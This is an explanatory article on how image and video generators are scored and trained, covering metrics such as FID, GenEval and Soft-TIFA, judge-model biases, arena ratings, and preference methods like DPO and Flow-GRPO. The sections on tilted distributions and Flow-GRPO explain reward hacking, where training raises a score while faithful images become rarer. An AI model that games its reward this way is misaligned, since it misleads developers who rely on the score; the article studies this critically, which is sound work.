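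When the grader gave a verdict, it agreed with people on 95.3 per cent of 365 questions. In 13 of the 17 disagreements, it failed an answer that people had passed. On 117 hard questions that required locating something, agreement was 91.5 per cent with the boxes and guide lines and 68.4 per cent without them.

All these scores predate OpenAI's Images 2.6.

### Changing the seed or the wording

A number called the seed determines the random noise that a diffusion model starts from. A different seed can change which requirements the picture meets, even if the prompt stays the same.

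Benchmark averages hide much of this variation. Shahabadi and colleagues ran six generators with four seeds each on a second test, T2I-CompBench++. SDXL's average score for colours was 0.593, with a standard deviation of 0.031 between seeds. Results for individual prompts could still have varied widely, because an average over 300 prompts would have a standard deviation of about 0.03 even if each picture passed or failed on a coin toss. Infinity-8B's standard deviation was only 0.003, which suggests that it tends to get the same prompts right each time.

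Hu and colleagues ran GPT-Image-2.5 through GenOlympiad twice. The overall strict scores were 14.9 and 14.2, but the symbolic systems score fell from 20.5 to 13.5 and the world knowledge score rose from 6.8 to 11.5. Small differences on a single axis therefore mean little.

In that experiment, 702 tasks got the same score both times and at most 99 changed, so the two runs together solved at most about 21 per cent of the tasks. If every task had had the same chance of success, two runs would have solved about 27 per cent. Most failures on these prompts were persistent, so retrying with the same wording would rarely have helped.

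There is less evidence on wording, because most rewriting experiments also add information. PromptEnhancer's rewrites come closest to testing wording alone, since they were meant to preserve the original constraints and hardly changed the overall score. Yet the strict score for computation rose from 6.5 to 15.2, while the spatial score fell by 9.5 points. Both changes were larger than any from rerunning the original prompts, so wording probably matters for some kinds of request even when the average stays the same.

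The café owner could separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs by writing her request in five ways and running each version four times. If every version succeeds about half the time, she should keep the wording and pick the best picture. If one version succeeds all four times and another never does, changing the words will help more than another run.

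## How generated images and video are scored, and when the scores mislead

A café owner who asks an image generator for "two red cups left of a blue plate" can check the picture at a glance. A developer measuring how often the generator gets such requests right has thousands of pictures to check, and usually relies on an automatic score. Some of these scores are calculated without the request, while others take it into account but are still high when the cups are on the wrong side.

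### Realism and similarity

The best-known score for realism, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. An image-recognition network called Inception turns each image into a vector. If the real images' vectors have mean μ_r and covariance Σ_r, and the generated images' vectors have mean μ_g and covariance Σ_g, then

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r-\mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

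A lower distance is better. It grows if the average generated image differs from the average real one, or if the generated images vary less than the real ones, for example because every cup appears from the same angle.

The FID formula doesn't include the prompt, so shuffling 10,000 pictures until each was paired with the wrong request would leave the score unchanged. FID also can't grade a single picture, so one empty blue plate barely changes the score if the set as a whole resembles real photographs. Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026) point out in *DynEval* that FID is limited even as a measure of realism, because it assumes that features learned for sorting images into classes can represent how real an image looks. Fréchet Video Distance applies the same formula to vectors from a network that recognises actions in clips. It can register unnatural motion, but it also ignores the prompt.

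CLIPScore does use the prompt. CLIP's two encoders turn the image and the prompt into vectors u and v, and the score is

$$\mathrm{CLIPScore} = 2.5\,\max(\cos(u,v),\,0).$$

CLIP's vectors may not record which object is red or which is on the left, so a picture with the colours and sides swapped may get about the same CLIP score as a correct one. A low score doesn't identify the error, which could be in the number of objects, their colours or the layout. For video, developers often average the score over frames, which ignores the order of events.

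### Detecting the objects

GenEval, the test of objects, colours, counts and positions behind some of the results on complex prompts, replaces the single similarity with separate checks. Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GENEVAL*, describe the procedure:

1. A detector outlines the objects in the picture and gives each a confidence. GenEval keeps those above 0.3, or above 0.9 when it has to count, because the detector otherwise reports too many.
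2. A program checks that the right kinds of object are present, in the right number.
3. To check a colour, the software crops the picture to one object and paints the background grey. CLIP then picks the closest colour name.
4. To check a position, the program compares the centres of the objects' boxes, which have to be a minimum distance apart.
5. The picture passes only if it meets every requirement.

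GenEval can't fully check the café owner's prompt, whatever the generator draws, because its detector was trained on COCO, a collection of photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object, and plates aren't among them. If she asked for a bowl instead, the program could run all the checks, although GenEval's own prompts never combine a count, two colours and a position. It could still make mistakes. The detector may put two overlapping cups in one box or fail to recognise clip-art cups. The table showing through a cup's handle may cause an error in the colour check. An unwanted teapot beside the bowl also wouldn't affect the result.

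Ghosh and colleagues compared GenEval's results with human judgements on 1,200 images, a third of which were retrieved from a web collection rather than generated. GenEval agreed with individual people 83 per cent of the time, while pairs of people agreed with each other 88 per cent of the time. CLIPScore agreed with people 80 per cent of the time when its pass mark was chosen to suit each task. It did slightly better than GenEval on single objects and colours, but 22 percentage points worse on counting.

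### Asking questions about the picture

A model that answers questions about images isn't limited to 80 kinds of object. In the method called TIFA, a language model turns the prompt into N questions with expected answers a_i, and a vision model looks at the picture and gives its own answers â_i. The score is the share that match:

$$\mathrm{TIFA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\hat a_i = a_i].$$

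For the cups, the questions might be whether there are cups, how many there are, what colour they are, whether there is a plate, what colour it is, and whether the cups are to the left of the plate. A picture that is correct except that the cups are on the right scores five out of six, or 0.83.

If the picture has no plate, "Is the plate blue?" has no sensible answer, but the vision model may still output "yes". If it also outputs "yes" when asked whether the cups are to the left of the plate, the picture again gets 0.83. A Davidsonian scene graph prevents this by recording which questions depend on others. When the answer to "Is there a plate?" is no, the questions about its colour and position fail automatically, and the score drops to 0.50.

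Neither method can find a fault that no question covers. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) notes that TIFA's language model may leave parts of a complicated prompt out of its questions. If no question covers the side, the image with the misplaced cups gets full marks. Questions about what the prompt mentions also miss unwanted additions, which is why a check of this kind did not detect the literal dragons in illustrations of figurative sentences.

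VQAScore avoids writing a list of questions. It asks the vision model one question containing the whole prompt and uses the probability of a "yes":

$$\mathrm{VQAScore} = P(\text{“Yes”} \mid \text{image}, \text{“Does this image show \{prompt\}?”}).$$

Unlike a count of right answers, the probability can reflect doubt. But if the picture with the cups on the right scores 0.8, the developer can't tell whether the layout is wrong or the picture is correct but the cups are hard to see.

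Marjit and colleagues compared these scores with human ratings on several sets of images. On TIFA's set, the rank correlation was 0.30 for CLIPScore and 0.70 for VQAScore. On GenEval's set, it was 0.07 for CLIPScore, 0.48 for the detector and 0.51 for VQAScore. Their own scorer correlated best with the human ratings on most of the sets, but they had no obvious reason to favor one older method over another.

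### How GenEval drifted from human judgment

GenEval's 83 per cent agreement was measured on images available in 2023. Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight generators released from 2022 to 2025. Three people judged whether each image matched its prompt and, separately, whether its objects were well formed, so that badly drawn objects were less likely to affect the first judgement. The study collected 23,226 annotations, including those for extra images that six of the generators made from rewritten prompts.

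These are the results for the original prompts. The last column is a calculation explained below the table.

| Generator | GenEval score (%) | Human score (%) | Gap (points) | Gap from a fixed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 | −2.3 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 | 7.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 | 8.1 |
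| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 | 6.9 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 | 11.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 | 12.9 |

Researchers often report gains of 2 or 3 points on GenEval, so an error of 17.7 points can easily reverse a ranking. It did so for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which people rated highest but GenEval ranked below Qwen-Image and Bagel.

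Kamath and colleagues blame the growing gap, which they call benchmark drift, on changes in the images. COCO's photographs usually show dining tables from above, with chairs or people around them. When Bagel generated a dining table in another style, the detector found a bench but no table.

Part of the gap would have opened even if the detector's accuracy had not changed. If it always failed 15 per cent of correct images and passed 15 per cent of wrong ones, close to its error rate in 2023, the two kinds of error would nearly cancel out for a weak generator. A strong generator produces few wrong images that could pass by mistake, so almost every error would lower its score. The last column shows the resulting gap, which is 0.3h − 15 points when people accept h per cent of the images.

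That simple formula reproduces much of the rise. It can't explain why Gemini's gap is so much larger than Qwen-Image's, even though people scored the two almost the same, or why Flux.1-dev's gap is nearly twice that of Stable Diffusion 3 medium. Those differences support Kamath and colleagues' explanation, because they imply that something about the images themselves must matter. The cause makes little difference to anyone reading a leaderboard, because the score is too low either way, and by a different amount for each generator.

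The drift also hid how easy GenEval had become. With rewritten prompts, people accepted 94.8 to 96.7 per cent of images from the last four generators in the table, so the test could barely distinguish between them.

### GenEval 2 and Soft-TIFA

The replacement, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts built from templates. They draw on 40 objects (half of them from outside COCO), 18 attributes (colours, materials and patterns), nine relations and the numbers two to seven. Kamath and colleagues measure a prompt's complexity by counting its "atoms", which are its objects, attributes, numbers and relations. "Two red cups left of a blue plate" has six. The benchmark has 100 prompts for each atom count from three to ten. One of the ten-atom prompts is "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants".

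For half the prompts, people marked which atoms each image got right. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 84.4 per cent of atoms right, but only 31.0 per cent of its images had every atom right. Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts had the highest share of fully correct images, at 35.8 per cent. Models rarely failed to draw the requested objects. Qwen-Image, for example, drew them 99 per cent of the time but put them in the right relative positions only 60 per cent of the time. On the most complex prompts, Flux.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image averaged close to zero.

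The automatic score, Soft-TIFA, combines TIFA's separate questions with VQAScore's probabilities. Templates produce one question per atom, so none goes missing, and a vision model gives a probability p_i to each correct answer. There are two ways to average them:

$$\mathrm{AM}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i, \qquad \mathrm{GM}=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N}p_i\Big)^{1/N}.$$

If the vision model scores a picture of the cups 0.9 for number, 0.9 for colour and 0.2 for position, the arithmetic mean is 0.67, which looks like a fair attempt. The geometric mean is 0.55, because a low value pulls down a product more than a sum. Kamath and colleagues use the arithmetic mean to estimate how many atoms are right and the geometric mean to estimate how many whole images are right.

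The geometric mean is still lenient, and more so for longer prompts. With nine items at 0.9 and one at 0.2, it rises to 0.77, although the cups are just as clearly on the wrong side. This may be one reason why Soft-TIFA overestimates whole-image accuracy. Its geometric mean exceeded the human score for all eight generators, by 2.7 to 13.6 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 44.6, while people accepted 31.0 per cent of its images.

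Soft-TIFA ranks images better than VQAScore and TIFA. Given one correct image and one incorrect image, it scores the correct one higher 94.5 per cent of the time, compared with 92.4 per cent for VQAScore and 91.6 per cent for TIFA. But its lead may depend on the type of prompt. In Marjit and colleagues' comparison, Soft-TIFA matched human ratings better than VQAScore on four sets of images and worse on two.

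Replacing the detector with a vision model doesn't by itself stop drift. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore with three versions of the Qwen vision model, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. Each version separated right from wrong images well for generators older than itself and less well for newer ones. This is stronger evidence of drift than the gap in average scores, because how well a model separates right from wrong images doesn't depend on how many are right. Soft-TIFA declined less, possibly because simple questions are easier to answer about an unfamiliar style of image. Kamath and colleagues warn that it could still drift over a longer period. They also recommend open judge models, because a company can change or withdraw a closed one, making the measurement impossible to repeat.

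### An audit of GenEval by another model

Mun, Cho and Ok (2026) give more recent evidence against the old detector in *EPIC*, which describes a system that checks a generated picture against its prompt, then edits or redraws it if something is wrong. The system scored 90.0 per cent on the original GenEval, which rejected 227 of its pictures. When Mun and colleagues rechecked the rejected pictures with GPT-5.5, it passed 190 of them, or 83.7 per cent. The detector had missed a baseball bat beside a fork in one picture, and GenEval had labelled a red apple pink in another. GPT-5.5 overturned all 16 rejections for missing one of two objects, and 29 of the 41 for the colour of a single object.

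The audit only compares one model's judgements with another's, and no person labelled the disputed pictures. Taken at face value, it would raise EPIC's score to about 98 per cent, but a judge that approved nearly everything would have produced much the same result. Because GPT-5.5 examined only rejected pictures, the audit couldn't find any that the detector had wrongly passed, so it could raise the score but not lower it. Mun and colleagues left the reported score unchanged and caution that 83.7 per cent isn't the detector's error rate on correct images.

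The human study makes the result believable. GenEval rejected 24.6 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's pictures, while people rejected 6.9 per cent. People must therefore have accepted at least 72 per cent of the pictures GenEval rejected (17.7 of every 24.6). A more convincing audit would have people label a sample from a mix of rejected pictures, accepted pictures and deliberate failures, without seeing the detector's verdicts.

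### Testing the judge models

Researchers can measure how easily a judge model approves things. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) gave 26 models 1,804 cases, most with a question, an image and a written answer. Each model scored the answer from 1 to 10. Lee and colleagues then removed or replaced one of the inputs and asked for a new score. The models graded text about images rather than generated images, but both tasks require comparing words with a picture.

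If y is the original score and ŷ the score after the change, the measure of how much the judge reacts is

$$\mathrm{BD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\max(y-\hat y,\,0)}{y-1}\right],$$

averaged over cases with y above 1. A judge that drops every score to 1 when the evidence disappears gets 1, and one that never lowers a score gets 0. Going from 9 to 7 counts as 0.25. The table shows the average over all the judges and the results for three of the strongest models, with reasoning switched on.

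| What changes | All judges | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A black image replaces the picture | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| The question disappears | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| Both of these | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| The question comes from another case | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The picture comes from another case | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.30 |

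Nearly all the judges reacted to a mismatched question, which they could detect by comparing two pieces of text. The average reaction to a mismatched picture, the closest equivalent to a generated image that doesn't fit its prompt, was only about half the maximum. GPT-5.1's figure for a black image means that it would typically take about a point and a half off an answer worth 9. The low figures for a missing question are less worrying, because a judge can often guess the question from the answer.

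A good judge should also keep its score steady when a change doesn't matter, such as a slight alteration to the picture's appearance or a redundant caption. For these changes, Lee and colleagues use

$$\mathrm{BC} = \mathbb{E}\left[1-\frac{|y-\hat y|}{\max(y-1,\,S-y)}\right],$$

where S is the top of the scale, here 10. Average results on the four tests of this kind ranged from 0.84 to 0.91. High values mean little on their own, because a judge that gave every answer a 7 would get a perfect 1 here and 0 on the tests with missing evidence.

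A judge that must give a number has to choose one even when a black image makes the task impossible, so Lee and colleagues let three of the judges decline. They declined in 6.5 to 26.1 per cent of cases, and the overall results for the remaining cases were only slightly different. Instructions to inspect each input in turn helped more, raising one Qwen judge's average over all nine tests from 0.66 to 0.73. The judges also tended to prefer longer answers and their own answers. A company's model may therefore be a poor choice for ranking that company's generator against its rivals.

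#### Why other studies find close agreement

*GENIUS* (An, Yang et al., 2026) found that a judge model and people gave almost identical ratings. Its 510 tasks give an image generator invented rules to follow, for example that a plain blue square means "remove this object". Gemini 3 Pro rates the results from 0 to 2. Five experts also rated 100 images from two generators, and their ratings correlated with Gemini's at 0.963 for one generator and 0.966 for the other. The average difference between the experts' ratings and Gemini's was 0.06 to 0.11 points, depending on the measure.

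These results are consistent with Lee and colleagues' because the judge had a much easier task. People had written a description of the correct result for every task, so Gemini only had to compare the image with that description. The image was always present and had been generated for that task. GenOlympiad's graders likewise agreed with people far more often when boxes and guide lines were drawn on the image. Gemini 3 Pro was also one of the judges that reacted most strongly when Lee and colleagues blacked out or swapped the image.

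An and colleagues then used an older judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which gave lower scores but ranked the generators in the same order. In Lee and colleagues' tests, this model hardly reacted to a black image (0.08) or a mismatched one (0.21). Evidently, a judge can rank generators well when given the correct answer and still be unreliable when it has to detect that the evidence is missing. The agreement in GENIUS is good evidence for judges that work from a written answer key, but much weaker evidence for a judge that receives only a picture and a prompt such as "two red cups left of a blue plate".

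### What people's votes measure

Human comparison needs neither a detector nor a judge model. On public websites called arenas, visitors see two pictures made from the same prompt, without the generators' names, and pick the one they prefer. Many arenas turn the votes into Elo ratings, which come from chess. If generators A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected share of votes for A is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

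After each vote, A's rating changes by K(S_A − E_A), where S_A is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie, and K sets the step size. If two generators both start at 1,000 and K is 32, the winner moves to 1,016 and the loser to 984. A generator with a 100-point lead should win about 64 per cent of votes. Some arenas instead fit a closely related model, the Bradley–Terry model, to all the votes at once, so the order of the votes doesn't matter.

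The votes measure which pictures visitors prefer on the arena's prompts. That is useful, and people can react to faults that nobody thought to put on a checklist. But the rating doesn't include their reasons. Suppose generator A puts the cups on the correct side nine times in ten and B only six times in ten, but most voters look at the lighting, and B wins 60 per cent of the votes. B's rating ends up about 70 points higher. One picture can also win when both are wrong, so an arena of generators that all misplace the cups would still produce an orderly ranking. Voters usually didn't write the prompt, and they may be unable to check a chart or a historical costume.

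Ratings are clearer when people answer separate questions about how a picture looks and how well it fits the prompt. Mun and colleagues asked 25 volunteers both questions in a test of EPIC on 200 varied prompts. With ties counted as half, the volunteers preferred EPIC's pictures to the same generator's ordinary output 51.3 per cent of the time for looks and 54.1 per cent for fitting the prompt. Neither result differed significantly from an even split, but that doesn't prove that the two sets of pictures are equally good.

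In the same comparison, EPIC looked much better, slightly better or worse depending on which automatic score was used. On those 200 prompts, it raised VQAScore from 0.856 to 0.896 but lowered two scores from models trained to predict human preference, ImageReward (1.206 to 1.038) and HPS-v3 (11.01 to 10.61). On GenEval 2's prompts, the geometric mean of Soft-TIFA more than doubled, from 34.2 to 71.5 per cent. Some of the difference must come from the prompts, since GenEval 2's often specify counts and positions, which EPIC checks. But people didn't rate the GenEval 2 pictures, and EPIC runs some of its checks with a model from the same Qwen3-VL family as Soft-TIFA's judge, so the two might make the same mistakes.

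### When a score is evidence of faithfulness

A developer can test a score before relying on it. To count as evidence of faithfulness, it should meet these conditions:

- The score depends on both the request and the picture. A correct picture of the cups should lose most of its marks when the prompt changes to "two blue cups right of a red plate", and a black square should get none.
- The checks cover everything the user needs, including what the prompt only implies and what should be absent.
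- One serious failure can't disappear into an average. The developer should publish the share of pictures that pass every check as well as the mean.
- People agree with the score on wrong pictures as well as right ones, using recent output from the generators under comparison. If only 5 per cent of pictures are wrong, a random sample of 200 will contain about ten of them, so the checkers need to seek out more.
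- The difference between two generators is larger than both the judge's errors and the variation between repeated runs.
- The system didn't use the same score, or a closely related model, to train on or to choose its pictures. If it did, the developer needs a separate check.

A score can meet nearly all of these conditions and still measure only prompt adherence, because its questions usually come from the prompt. Suppose the café owner wants the cups on the left so that her opening hours will fit on the right. A picture with a blue plate filling the right side would still pass every question about cups, colours and positions. To test faithfulness, the checklist has to include the empty space. She would need to write or at least approve that requirement, preferably before she sees any pictures.

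## Training models toward faithful outputs

A developer who wants an image generator to produce more faithful images can start by making its training captions more detailed. For example, replacing "menu outside a café" with a caption that lists the dishes and mentions the two red cups on the windowsill gives the model more to learn from without changing the loss function.

According to Han and colleagues, OpenAI trained a separate model to write detailed captions, then trained its 2023 image generator, DALL·E 3, on them. This technique, called recaptioning, also supplies text for video clips that came with little or none.

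A generator trained on long captions works best with long prompts, so OpenAI also expanded users' prompts, which can add things the user never wanted. The generator also learns the captioning model's errors. If the captioning model counts three cups as four, the generator learns to draw three cups for "four cups". A captioning model that describes only what is in the image will rarely write "a table with no flowers", so recaptioning may do little to help the generator handle negation.

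### Tilting the distribution

Most other methods score finished outputs and train the model towards high scores. If r(x, y) is the score, or reward, of output y for request x, the target is a new distribution

$$p^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; p(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Here p is the original model's distribution, Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (Wang, Ermon and colleagues, 2026) explains where the formula comes from. Training tries to maximise the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new distribution has moved from the original, and p* is the exact solution. Researchers call p* a tilted distribution. The ReALM-GEN workshop's *Real-World Constrained and Preference-Aligned Flow and Diffusion-Based Models* (2026) treats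 controlled generation in general as sampling from a tilted distribution.

Suppose the café owner asks for two red cups to the left of a blue plate, and the generator is equally likely to produce either of two images. One is faithful, and the reward model scores it 1.0. The other has the cups on the wrong side but prettier lighting, and scores 1.5.

| β | Wrong image | Faithful image | Average reward |
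|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% | 1.25 |
| 1 | 62% | 38% | 1.31 |
| 0.25 | 88% | 12% | 1.44 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 1% | 1.50 |

The average reward rises in every row while faithful images become rarer. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score used in training without improving what the score was meant to measure. A larger β limits the damage but would equally limit the benefit of a good reward. If the two scores were swapped, the same training at β = 0.25 would produce the faithful image 88 per cent of the time.

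The formula also implies a loss of diversity. Suppose two posters are both correct, but one scores 1.2 and the other 1.0 because raters slightly preferred the first one's background. At β = 0.1, the generator makes the first poster 88 per cent of the time. The tilt also cannot add anything new. If the original model never puts the cups on the left, reweighting by reward leaves that probability at zero.

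### Fitting a reward model

Developers usually get the reward from a model trained on people's choices:

1. A generator makes two images from one prompt, and a person picks the better one.
2. A network takes the prompt and each image and gives each image a number, r_w for the winner and r_l for the loser.
3. Training adjusts the network to lower the loss −log σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).
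4. The developer repeats this over many pairs, then uses the network to score new images.

This is the Bradley–Terry model that some arenas use to rank generators. In the example, scores of 1.5 and 1.0 predict that σ(0.5), or 62 per cent, of people will choose the image with the cups on the wrong side. The table shows the same figure at β = 1, because that setting reproduces the voters' split when the two images start out equally likely. At β = 0.25, training turns the voters' mild preference for pretty light, 62 to 38, into an 88 to 12 split against the correct image.

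The loss depends only on the difference between the reward model's scores for the two images, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change it. The model learns which image people prefer, but not whether either is good enough.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the same pairs without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for p* gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^{*}(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

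If p_θ, the model in training, takes the place of p*, this expression can go straight into the Bradley–Terry loss. Z(x) is the same for both images and cancels, which leaves

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

For a language model, these probabilities are products of token probabilities, but computing the probability of a diffusion model's finished image is impractical. Diffusion-DPO instead measures how well the model removes noise. It adds noise to both images, then uses the model being trained and a frozen copy of the original to predict that noise. For each image, it subtracts the squared error of the model being trained from that of the frozen copy. This difference, multiplied by a constant, replaces the logarithm of the probability ratio.

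Suppose the frozen copy's error is 0.10 on both images, and the trained model's is 0.08 on the winner and 0.11 on the loser. The improvements are 0.02 and −0.01, a difference of 0.03. Errors of 0.11 and 0.14 would give the same difference, and so the same loss, even though the model would be worse than the frozen copy on both images. A falling loss therefore doesn't prove that the model has improved at producing the preferred kind of image.

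*Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that Diffusion-DPO's developers trained SDXL on more than 851,000 human choices from the Pick-a-Pic dataset. A version trained on an AI model's choices performed about as well. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) reports that, on one set of prompts, Diffusion-DPO raised SDXL's score from ImageReward, a model trained to predict preferences, from 0.60 to 0.95. The CLIP score, which measures similarity to the prompt, rose from 0.355 to 0.369. Another preference method, MAPO, raised the ImageReward score to 0.70 and had the highest aesthetic score of the methods tested, but left the CLIP score almost unchanged at 0.356. CLIP scores can't establish whether objects are on the correct side of an image, but the contrast suggests that SDXL learned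 different things from people's preferences under the two methods.

Pairwise comparisons also omit how much better one image is than the other. Wang and colleagues' method uses a reward model's scores for every candidate image, and they report that it beats pairwise methods on SDXL and an older model. The method uses more of the information in the scores, but it doesn't make the reward more faithful.

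### Adding randomness to a flow model

DPO trains a model on a fixed set of images, while reinforcement learning uses new images that the model generates during training. Each new image receives a reward, and the model becomes more likely to repeat the steps that led to high rewards. This requires trying different steps from the same point and calculating the probability of each. A flow model allows neither, because the starting noise determines every later step.

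Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solve this by changing the sampling rule. If y_s is the partly generated image at noise level s, v is the direction the network predicts and h is the step size, an ordinary step goes to y_s − hv. The new step is

$$y_{s-h} = y_s - h v - \frac{h\,\sigma_s^2}{2s}\,\hat{\varepsilon} + \sigma_s \sqrt{h}\;\xi,$$

where ε̂ is the network's estimate of the noise in the image, ξ is fresh random noise and σ_s sets how much of it to add. The software removes slightly more of the estimated noise than usual and adds new noise in its place. With small enough steps, these amounts balance, so the distribution of images at each noise level stays the same as before. Since ξ follows a normal distribution, the software can also calculate each step's probability.

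Training then uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from language models. The generator makes a group of images from one prompt, and image i gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)},$$

where R_i is its reward. Training makes the steps behind images with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, with a cap on the size of each update and a KL penalty for moving away from the original model.

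For counting, the reward is 1 minus the error as a fraction of the requested number. Suppose the prompt asks for three bowls and four images show three, two, four and six. Their rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.67 and 0, and their advantages are about 1.1, 0.2, 0.2 and −1.6. The images with two and four bowls are weakly reinforced because their rewards are slightly above the group's average. If all four images had shown six bowls, their rewards would have been equal, with no difference to learn from.

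Generating so many images takes a lot of computation, so Liu and colleagues use 10 denoising steps during training and the usual 40 afterwards. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on three kinds of reward. The first was GenEval's checks of objects, counts, colours and positions, which raised the model's GenEval score from 63 to 95 per cent. The second was the accuracy of text on a sign, measured by the number of single-character changes needed to correct it. For example, "LEEK SOAP" for "LEEK SOUP" needs one change in nine characters and scores 0.89. Training on this reward raised accuracy from 59 to 92 per cent. The third was PickScore, a model that predicts people's preferences.

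Those gains are large, and the training set excluded the test prompts, including versions with the objects reordered. But the training prompts came from the same templates, and in both cases the reward and the test used the same measurement. GenEval's detector makes mistakes, so some of the rise to 95 per cent could come from drawing objects in a style the detector recognises. Liu and colleagues checked for side effects with four other automatic quality scores on more varied prompts and found little change. This makes severe reward hacking unlikely, but none of those scores can confirm that the objects are in the right places.

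Without the KL penalty, training on PickScore maintained image quality but made the images for a given prompt look alike. Adding the penalty prevented this and achieved a similar reward, though training took longer. Stopping the unpenalised training early was not an adequate substitute. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes image and video models as especially susceptible to reward hacking. Later work has also changed the sampling method. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025), for example, trains flow models without adding noise at each step.

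### Text, music and video

The best case for using preference training to improve grounding comes from text. Han and colleagues cite OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained on human demonstrations and rankings. When users supplied the source material, it added unsupported information in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. People can spot unsupported additions when they have the source. The comparison covers the whole training process, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the rankings.

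For music, MR-FlowDPO builds preference pairs from automatic scores of audio quality, relevance and musicality. In a listening test on 100 pairs of clips, the trained model's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 16.7 ± 10 percentage points for overall preference, but by only 1.9 ± 9.3 points for agreement with the text. The second result shows no clear improvement, though the margin of error allows for a modest one, and a smaller version of the model improved on both measures.

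In LiFT, a method for video, people explain their ratings. Adding these explanations raised the reward model's accuracy on new ratings from 87.1 to 93.6 per cent. Han and colleagues point out that the video generator trained with this reward was tested only on automatic benchmarks, so it is unclear whether people would have noticed a difference.

Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tried to cover every modality at once in *Align Anything*. They collected 200,000 preferences on eight tasks involving text, images, audio and video. To find out how consistent such preferences are, they had ten people compare 100 pairs of outputs for each task, with and without written feedback on the outputs' faults. The table shows how often the ten people's choices agreed.

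| Output | Choice alone | With written feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Text from a text prompt | 73.2% | 74.1% |
| Text about an image | 62.5% | 70.5% |
| Image | 63.2% | 69.2% |
| Video | 60.8% | 65.8% |
| Audio | 58.7% | 64.3% |

Two people choosing between two outputs at random would agree half the time, so the audio preferences contain little that everyone shares. Written feedback helped most with text about images, perhaps because it pointed people to details they would otherwise have overlooked.

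Ji and colleagues also train on the feedback. One model learns to write a critique and suggest improvements, and the original model uses these to revise its output. The original and revised versions form a preference pair. On LLaVA-Bench, a test of questions about images, training on these pairs raised a small LLaVA model's score from 90.0 to 97.4, while DPO on ordinary preferences lowered it to 88.2. For Chameleon, a model that generates images, the ImageReward score rose from −0.80 to −0.65 with ordinary DPO and to −0.46 with these pairs.

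Ji and colleagues report an average improvement 5.83 times that of ordinary preference training. The multiple is misleading, because some of the gains from ordinary training were close to zero. On questions about videos, for example, feedback increased the gain fourteenfold, but only from 0.02 to 0.28 on a base score of 3.01. Although the dataset includes preferences about generated video and audio, the main experiments test only text and image outputs.

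### Where preference and faithfulness separate

*Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a human preference as a mixture of image quality, agreement with the prompt and personal taste. The mixture is useful as long as bad images are usually bad in every respect. When nearly all the images look good, preferences can fail to reflect how well an image matches the prompt.

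*CAST* (Yu and Lu, 2026) tested how well PickScore measures whether images follow their prompts, using 307,772 images from four strong open generators. Almost all of the images scored highly on PickScore, with averages between 0.887 and 0.907. When two images came from the same prompt, PickScore and GenEval 2, which checks each requirement separately, gave the higher score to the same image in 52.5 to 56.7 per cent of pairs, depending on the generator. Pairs that are about equally correct pull this figure towards 50 per cent, so it somewhat exaggerates PickScore's weakness. Even so, a developer who trained one of these generators on PickScore would get very little information about whether it followed the prompt.

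Part of the problem is that the winning image in a training pair can itself be flawed. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows winning images from Pick-a-Pic with damaged details or unnatural colours. If both images in a pair put the cups on the wrong side, the person still has to choose one, and the model learns to imitate it. Chen and colleagues also found that training on rewards raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's preference scores but made its images more uniform in style.

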